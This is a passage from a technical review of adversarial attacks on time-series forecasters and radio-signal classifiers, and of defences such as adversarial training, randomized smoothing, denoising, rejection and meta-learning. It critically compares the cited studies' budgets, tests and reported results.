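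Across four models, the new attack raised the average error by 11 percent on data from electrical transformers, 26 percent on electricity use and 10 percent on traffic. The rule did not weaken the attack when the attacker did not know the model. Attacks computed on TimesNet with separate changes for every window hardly affected the other three models, and the consistent attack did slightly better, raising their error by only about 1 percent.

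### An attacker who cannot see the future

A consistent perturbation can still be impossible to apply in real time. The attack by Su and colleagues chooses p_t using windows that start at time t and run 95 steps further, and it compares the model's forecasts with the true values for another 96 steps. With hourly data, the attacker would have to know the next eight days of readings, so the attack suits someone who edits stored records rather than someone who alters readings as they arrive.

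*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a neural network that forecasts a household's electricity use for the next minute. The attacker has only a buffer of recent data and may make changes at about one time step in ten. At each step, the attacker computes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a chosen probability, and attacks if this interval is wider than about 90 percent of recent ones. Each change is limited to 5, 10 or 15 percent of the range seen in the initial buffer, so the attacker knows the limit in advance.

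On the attacked steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as large as under a baseline attack that did not target particular steps. The paper attributes this to attacking when the forecaster is confident, but a wide interval means that it is uncertain. Wide intervals tend to occur around peaks and sudden changes in demand, when forecasts are often poor even without an attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not report the error without an attack for the same steps, so it is unclear how much of the difference the attack caused. The advantage over the baseline also shrank as the perturbation budget grew. With an iterated form of FGSM on one of the two datasets, the error was more than twice the baseline's at a budget of 5 percent of the range, but only 8 percent higher at 15 percent.

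The setting is not fully live either. FGSM needs the true next value to compute its loss, which a real-time attacker would not yet have. The paper does not explain what the attacker would use instead, though the forecaster's own prediction is one possibility. If FGSM alters the whole window at the chosen steps, as it normally does, it also changes readings that the system has already stored.

The selective attack was harder for a detector to separate from clean data. With FGSM at 5 percent, the detector's F1 score was 0.165 for the selective attack and 0.369 for the baseline. If a tenth of the inputs are attacked, a detector that flags every input scores 0.18, so a score of 0.165 is no better than that. But a detector with many false alarms may still flag most of the real attacks, and whether anyone would respond depends on how operators handle the alarms.

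### Training the attack against the detector

An attacker who expects a learned detector can include it in the optimisation, as Bahramali and colleagues did for radio. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, applied the idea to models that classify short recordings, such as power consumption curves and hand movements. Their attack repeats the step

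xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + ε · sign(∇[L(f(xᵗ), y) − α log D(xᵗ)]),

where f is the classifier, L is its loss and D is the detector's estimate of the probability that someone has altered the series. The weight α determines how much the attack gives up in damage to look normal.

They first trained the detector on strong, obvious attacks. Whenever its accuracy exceeded 90 percent, they made the attacks 20 percent weaker and trained it further, so that it learned to recognise small changes too. The attack then worked against this fixed detector. The table gives averages over six datasets and four kinds of classifier. Both scores are 1 minus an F1 score, the classifier's for damage and the detector's for concealment, so higher is better for the attacker:

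| Attack | Damage to the classifier | Concealment from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Earlier attack with smoothed perturbations | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Iterated FGSM with the detector term | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Adding the detector to the loss made the attack much harder to detect and only somewhat less damaging. The resulting attack also scored better on both measures than the earlier method, which penalises jagged or large perturbations without using a detector. A concealment score of 0.88 corresponds to an F1 score of 0.12. If half of the inputs were altered and the detector rarely flagged clean ones, it would have found about 7 percent of the attacks.

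However, Sokerin and colleagues measured concealment with the same detector they had trained the attack against. They also used these same scores to choose the best settings and iteration for each attack. A defender who trained a second detector and kept it secret might find many more of the attacks.

The detector term does not limit the perturbation's size. As written, the attack never projects its result back into a norm ball, so 40 steps of 0.03 can move a value by up to 1.2, which is more than one standard deviation if the series has been rescaled to unit variance. The method also worked poorly with SimBA, which tries one change after another without using gradients. Sokerin and colleagues suspect that SimBA's random changes gave the detector no clear pattern to learn, and a detector that has learned little cannot guide the attack.

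## How the chosen limit shapes defences and their tests

Defenders need a perturbation limit as much as attackers do. They can train a model only against perturbations that somebody has chosen, and a proof of robustness holds only up to a stated size. Filters, denoisers and detectors often have no explicit limit, but their settings still work better against some perturbation sizes than others.

### Training with unequal budgets

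Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training usually uses a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to approximate the highest loss that a perturbation within the limit can cause. If a single ε sets the limit for every input, a model that takes pressures and temperatures is trained against changes of the same numerical size in both, whatever their units.

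*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) replaces the limit ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε on a perturbation δ with ‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal and the norm is L∞, each input i has its own limit of ε/Ωᵢᵢ, so a defender can allow changes of up to 0.5 bar on one channel and 2 °C on another. The defender can also exclude from the perturbation any inputs that the attacker cannot change.

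A limit defined with a full matrix can account for relations between channels. One version limits the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. This distance compares a change with the data's usual variation in the same direction. Suppose two pressure gauges each have a standard deviation of 1 bar and a correlation of 0.99. The limit then allows changes about 14 times as large when both gauges rise together as when one rises and the other falls. Training under this limit concentrates on consistent changes, which a monitor that compares the gauges would miss. But the limit allows a change to one gauge alone to be only about a seventh as large as the change to each gauge when both rise together, so the model is poorly prepared for an attacker who controls one gauge in a plant without such a monitor.

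Erdemir and colleagues tested their method on malware, credit applications and spam accounts, not on sensor signals. To compare budgets fairly, they gave each the same average L2 norm. Against an attack that rewrites malicious PDF files, a normally trained detector caught 11.1 percent of the files. Training with a uniform budget raised this to 87.4 percent, and training with a Mahalanobis budget raised it to 92.9 percent. The two adversarially trained detectors had almost the same accuracy on unaltered files.

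For time series, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ASAT*, give input i a budget of αᵢε, with

αᵢ ∝ |xᵢ| / |gᵢ|,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for that input. Large values may change more, and values to which the model is very sensitive may change less. To first order, each input can then raise the loss in proportion to its own size, so no single sensitive input dominates the training.

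That suits the paper's main aim of improving forecasts on new data. For a Transformer that predicted hourly trading volumes on the Tokyo stock exchange, ordinary adversarial training left the mean squared error at 0.219, while the scaled version lowered it to 0.201. For a linear model, both kinds of training gave nearly the same error. Robustness to attack was also similar.

The rule is an odd description of an attacker because it gives the smallest budgets to the inputs where an attacker would gain most. Erdemir and colleagues do nearly the opposite in one version, giving larger budgets to features that correlate strongly with the label. The factor |xᵢ| also depends on where the scale places zero. The inputs here are logarithms of prices and volumes, so quoting prices in thousands of yen would shift every log price and change its budget.

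### Attacks outside the trained set

Training against one budget gives no assurance about larger perturbations, and it may not help with smaller ones. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, trained a modulation classifier on clean signals and on FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.005. Its accuracy improved under FGSM attacks with ε = 0.001 or more, but under weaker attacks it could do worse than the original classifier. FGSM always uses its full budget, so the training data included no signals with smaller perturbations. The min-max objective also covers those smaller perturbations, but only an attack that searches the whole allowed region will find them.

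These values of ε look tiny because the dataset's samples have amplitudes of around 0.01. The study measured a PSR of −10 dB at ε = 0.002 on this dataset, but at ε = 0.25 on a second dataset of simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals. Raising ε from 0.002 to 0.005 adds 8 dB, so the classifier trained on perturbations with a PSR of about −2 dB, almost as strong as the signal. The researchers consider perturbations hidden only below −10 dB.

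Since a mismatch lowers accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained several classifiers, each for a different value of ε. A separate network estimates ε from the received signal, choosing among 0, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, and passes the signal to the matching classifier. The estimator was right 72 percent of the time and at most one level off in 97 percent of cases. It misclassified 31 percent of clean signals as attacked. At high SNRs and ε = 0.005, the defence raised accuracy from about 10 to about 60 percent, in line with the paper's headline gain of up to 50 percent. Accuracy on clean signals fell somewhat, mainly at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

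The defence worked much less well against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output. Training on FGSM perturbations made accuracy under DeepFool only 8 percent better than without a defence at SNRs above 0 dB. Training on DeepFool perturbations raised it to 57 percent at high SNRs. DeepFool's perturbations had a different shape from the FGSM ones but were not too large for the defence, since their average PSR at an SNR of 16 dB was −15.7 dB, about the same as for FGSM with ε = 0.001.

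### Guarantees up to a radius

Randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes a classifier's answer, regardless of how the attacker computes the perturbation. The defence makes many copies of the input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers.

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives answer A to a noisy copy. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the probability of answer A can fall no lower than

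Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < r, with r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) showed that this radius is tight, so p and σ alone cannot justify a larger one. Because p is not known exactly, the procedure reproduced in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) estimates a lower limit for p from a finite number of copies, and gives an answer and a radius only if that limit exceeds one half. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence.

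For a radio signal, the radius converts directly into a guaranteed perturbation-to-signal ratio:

PSR = r² / ‖x‖².

Take 128 IQ samples with a mean power of 1, so ‖x‖² = 128. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and r is 0.58. The guaranteed PSR is 0.338/128, or −25.8 dB. The same radius corresponds to a different PSR for a weaker or stronger signal:

| Mean signal power | Smoothing noise relative to signal | PSR guaranteed by r = 0.58 |
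|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 dB | −15.8 dB |
| 1 | −9 dB | −25.8 dB |
| 10 | −19 dB | −35.8 dB |

A fixed radius therefore protects weak signals at a higher PSR than strong ones. However, the weak signal in the table is weaker than the smoothing noise, so the classifier would be unlikely to recognise as many as 99 percent of its noisy copies. A defender could instead scale σ with the signal's amplitude, but the simple proof requires the same σ before and after the attack, and a perturbation changes the measured amplitude and therefore σ.

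The formula also shows how much noise a guarantee requires. For n real numbers, the largest perturbation the guarantee covers has Φ⁻¹(p)²/n times the power of the smoothing noise. In the example, n is 256 and this perturbation is 16.7 dB weaker than the noise. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the limit guaranteed at 99.9 percent confidence would be 12.5 dB below the smoothing noise. With 1,024 IQ samples instead of 128, it would be another 9 dB lower.

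Several papers adapt randomized smoothing to signals. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies it to modulation classification and adds a filter. A filter that amplifies no frequency cannot make a perturbation larger, so it does not weaken a guarantee computed on the filtered signal. The filter also removes out-of-band perturbations, but it doesn't help against an attacker who stays within the signal's band. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) builds on work that averages several models, which makes the outputs vary less and raises the lower bound on p. Raising that bound from 0.99 to 0.999 would increase the radius by a third, or 2.5 dB in PSR.

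Sensors with different units need different amounts of smoothing noise. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ is added to input i, the smoothed classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change as long as √(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p), where δᵢ is the perturbation to input i, p is the probability of the predicted class under the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Erdemir and colleagues also adapted smoothing to unequal perturbation budgets, and report better certification than with uniform budgets.

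Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler doubt that certificates have much practical use in radio, because a meaningful bound on the attacker's perturbation is hard to find. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is at least meaningful at the receiver, but whether an attacker can exceed −25.8 dB there depends on transmit power, antennas and distance.

### Noise that the receiver adds anyway

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), which uses smoothing as a defence for a modulation classifier, points out that received signals, unlike images, already contain noise. That noise gives some protection by itself if the attacker has to transmit before knowing it. The bound on the probability of answer A applies to any classifier, with the receiver's noise in place of the smoothing noise. Suppose a classifier recognises a certain signal 99 percent of the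 time, the input has 256 numbers, and the noise is Gaussian:

| PNR | Lowest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| −30 dB | 97% |
| −20 dB | 77% |
| −10 dB | 0.3% |

Ordinary receiver noise therefore limits the damage from very weak perturbations and guarantees almost nothing at −10 dB.

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, tested the effect of later noise directly. In one set-up, they added the perturbation just before the classifier. In the other, they then added Gaussian noise 20 dB below the signal, which the attacker could not predict. On a custom dataset of 16 digital schemes, a network that was always right without an attack behaved almost identically in the two set-ups:

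| PSR | Accuracy, perturbation added last | Accuracy, noise added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −25 dB | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| −20 dB | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| −15 dB | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Maroto and colleagues tested only one noise level, at most 5 dB stronger than the perturbation, which is too little to support their conclusion that perturbations can fool the network whatever the channel conditions. In the simulation by Sandler and colleagues, universal perturbations lost their advantage over plain noise as the noise increased.

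### Rounding, filtering and denoising

Another approach is to clean the input before the model receives it, most simply by quantising it more coarsely. If software rounds a signal to 16 levels across its range, a perturbation of 1 percent of the range is only 0.16 of a step. But as with rounding in a converter, a changing signal crosses the rounding thresholds often enough to preserve the perturbation on average. Rounding also stops a simple PGD attack because it has no useful gradient, but an attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there.

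Some defences filter out frequencies that the signal does not need, as Dompteur does for speech. This weakens ordinary attacks, but the band-limited attack by Wen and colleagues got through by staying within the signal's band.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* uses a neural network to reconstruct the signal. In training, the network receives mixtures

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·n,

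where x is a clean signal and n is Gaussian noise, and learns to predict x. In use, it receives the possibly attacked signal and an assumed value of t, called the start time. A low value tells it to expect a lot of noise.

The start time therefore acts as the defence's budget. If the signals have a mean power of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1 in both I and Q, the chosen start time of 0.85 puts the noise 12 dB below the signal. The tests used PGD with ε from 0.1 to 0.2, which caps the PSR at −17 to −11 dB on the same scale.

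The classifier had to distinguish 24 modulation schemes at an SNR of 10 dB. With the start time fixed at 0.85, its accuracy was:

| Attack | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | – |
| PGD, ε from 0.1 to 0.2 | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum, same budgets | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| AutoAttack (a set of four attacks), same budgets | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool, 1 to 5 steps | 62.2% | 60.1% |
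| Carlini–Wagner, 1 to 9 iterations | 63.7% | 61.3% |

The comparison model was adversarially trained with PGD at ε = 0.16. The paper reports the defence's advantage over this model as relative improvements, which are larger than the differences in percentage points. The 10.2 percent improvement on clean signals means an accuracy of 70 percent rather than about 63.5 percent, and the improvement of at least 20.6 percent under PGD means a gain of at least six to seven points. The difference was much larger under the strongest DeepFool attack, where the adversarially trained model classified only 30.2 percent of signals correctly. Training the denoiser took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.7 hours for adversarial training.

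Stronger denoising also removes useful detail. As the start time fell from 0.9 to 0.7, accuracy on clean signals fell from 80 to 38 percent. These "clean" signals already contain noise 10 dB below the signal, which the network cannot easily distinguish from the noise it should remove.

The results suggest that the attacks did not account for the denoiser. At a start time of 0.7, accuracy was 39.0 percent under PGD with ε = 0.1 and 37.7 percent without an attack. An attack that accounted for the denoiser should not improve accuracy. AutoAttack also did less damage than PGD, although it contains two improved versions of PGD. This is probably because its perturbations only just fooled the undefended classifier, so a small correction could undo them. The paper reports no attack whose gradient passes through the denoiser, and the defence's accuracy under such an attack could be much lower.

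Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested an older denoiser, an autoencoder that learns to reproduce clean signals. It raised accuracy to 50 percent at high SNRs for ε = 0.001, but accuracy fell to nearly 10 percent as ε increased. They note that earlier reports of its success used small perturbations.

### Refusing to classify

A classifier can reject a signal when it detects an attack. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2021) pass the values from a modulation classifier's last layer to a second classifier, which scores each modulation scheme. The system rejects the signal if the highest score is below a threshold. They set this threshold so that the system rejected 10 percent of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly.

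They also trained the network to be less confident by using label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with 0.91 and spreads the rest over the other ten classes. They added Gaussian noise with a stated variance of 0.003 to the training signals. At the amplitudes that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler plotted for the same public dataset, noise of that variance would be about 19 dB stronger than the signal. Either the signals had a different scale or 0.003 is the standard deviation, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which.

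The attacker in these tests knew about the rejection rule. The attack followed the gradient of the scores and counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and its score was above the threshold. It took one step in a fixed direction, however, and an iterative attack might have done better. The table gives results for some of the schemes at an SNR of 10 dB:

| Scheme | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Defended, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Defended, PNR 0 dB |
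|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 8-PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| 64-QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |

The defended figures count a rejected attack as a correct answer, so a system that rejected everything would score 100 percent. The figures can therefore only be interpreted alongside the 10 percent rejection rate on clean signals. AM-SSB, an analogue scheme, has the best result at −10 dB, but according to Maroto and colleagues its recordings in this dataset contain only noise. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise, the defence hardly helped for QPSK, 8-PSK and BPSK.

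*Conformal Shield* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) has the classifier return a set of possible schemes. The set includes each scheme that fits the signal about as well as correct labels fit most signals in held-out data, at a threshold that should include the true scheme for about 90 percent of clean signals. An unusually large set suggests an attack. At an SNR of 16 dB, the sets grew with the PSR under strong attacks such as PGD, but set size was a poor indicator for FGSM and at low PSRs. A second measure, which combines several slices of the same signal, changed noticeably even at −20 dB. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for either measure, so it is unclear how often an operator would have to investigate a clean signal. The PAPR test, which has a similar purpose, needed dozens of signals.

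Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, trained detectors for attacks on brain recordings. They limited every change to 0.1 on standardised signals, which gives a PSR of at most −20 dB if each channel has a variance of 1. They found attacks computed on the target model easier to detect than attacks computed on a substitute model. Part of this difference may arise because the tests on the target model included only successful attacks, while those with a substitute model also included failed attacks, which may have left fewer traces.

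### Adapting after deployment

Since nobody can train against every attack, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, train a modulation classifier to adjust quickly to new ones. Their method, meta-learning, treats each combination of an attack and a substitute network as a separate task. For task i, the model takes a trial step on some of the examples:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇L_support(θ).

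It then updates the starting point according to how well the adjusted model does on the other examples:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ L_query(θᵢ′).

Here α and β are step sizes. The resulting parameters can be adapted with only a few labelled signals. In a radio system, the labelled signals could be pilot signals, whose modulation the receiver already knows.

Owfi and colleagues trained on one public dataset and tested on another with longer signals and more difficult channels, using the seven schemes that the datasets share. The adapted models also used unlabelled signals from the new dataset. The table gives the share of attacked signals that each model misclassified:

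| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Adapted with 10 labelled signals per scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning | 53.6% | 39.1% |

Random guessing among seven schemes gives an error of 85.7 percent, so meta-learning helped considerably, but four in ten signals were still misclassified. Adaptation took less than half a second and used five labelled signals per scheme.

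Every attack method in the paper's tests was also used in training, although the paper describes the test attacks as completely unseen. The researchers combined five attack methods with eleven networks, and used 50 of the 55 combinations for training and the other five for testing. Each method belongs to eleven combinations, so at least six of them must have been in training. The paper also gives no numerical value for the perturbation budget, which makes its error rates impossible to compare with those of other defences.

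### How demanding the tests were

A test is adaptive if the attacker takes every part of the defence into account. The attacker's knowledge can matter a lot even without a defence. When Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler attacked a protocol classifier using FGSM at a PSR of −12 dB, its accuracy was 13 percent if the attacker knew the classifier exactly, 20 percent if the attacker had trained the same design from a different random start, and 48 percent if the attacker used another type of network. A defence tested only with attacks computed on other models can therefore look much stronger than it is.

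The radio defences differ in how closely their tests matched the deployed system:

| Defence | Did the attack take the defence into account? | Stated budget | SNRs in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, Zhang and colleagues | Yes, with one gradient step | PNR at the classifier's input | 10 dB |
| ε estimator, Zhang and colleagues | Apparently not | ε, with a PSR that leaves out the attacker's channel | −20 to 18 dB |
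| Denoising, *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* | Apparently not | L∞ at the classifier's input | 10 dB |
| Prediction sets, Wen and colleagues | Apparently not | PSR at the classifier's input | 16 dB |
| Meta-learning, Owfi and colleagues | No, only attacks on substitute models | No value | Full range in plots, averages in tables |

For the ε estimator, the PSR is the power of the perturbation the attacker generates divided by the power of the signal the defender receives. This ratio equals the PSR at the receiver only if the attacker's channel does not change the perturbation's power.

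The better defence can also change with SNR, which a test at a single SNR would not show. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that an ensemble of six classifiers was more accurate than their own defence at SNRs between −10 and 5 dB, but less accurate above 5 dB.

### What a robustness report must state

Two robustness figures for signals are comparable only if both reports give:

- **The budget:** its norm, value and unit, the number of samples it covers, and any separate limits for channels or frequencies.
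- **The place where it applies:** the attacker's transmitter, the receiver's input, the recorded signal or the normalised model input, along with the scaling constants needed to convert between them.
- **The reference level:** the range or power behind any ratio, and whether the signal power includes noise.
- **Accuracy at each SNR:** without an attack, under attack, and under random noise of the same power, with a definition of SNR.
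- **The attack:** what the attacker knows, the loss, the number of steps and restarts, and whether the gradient passes through every filter, denoiser and detector.
- **The training budget:** which perturbations the defence trained on, and its accuracy under smaller, larger and differently shaped ones.
- **Rejections and alarms:** how often the system rejects or flags clean signals, and whether a rejected attack counts as a correct answer.
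- **Certificates:** the smoothing noise, the number of noisy copies, the confidence level, and the guaranteed PSR for weak and strong signals separately.
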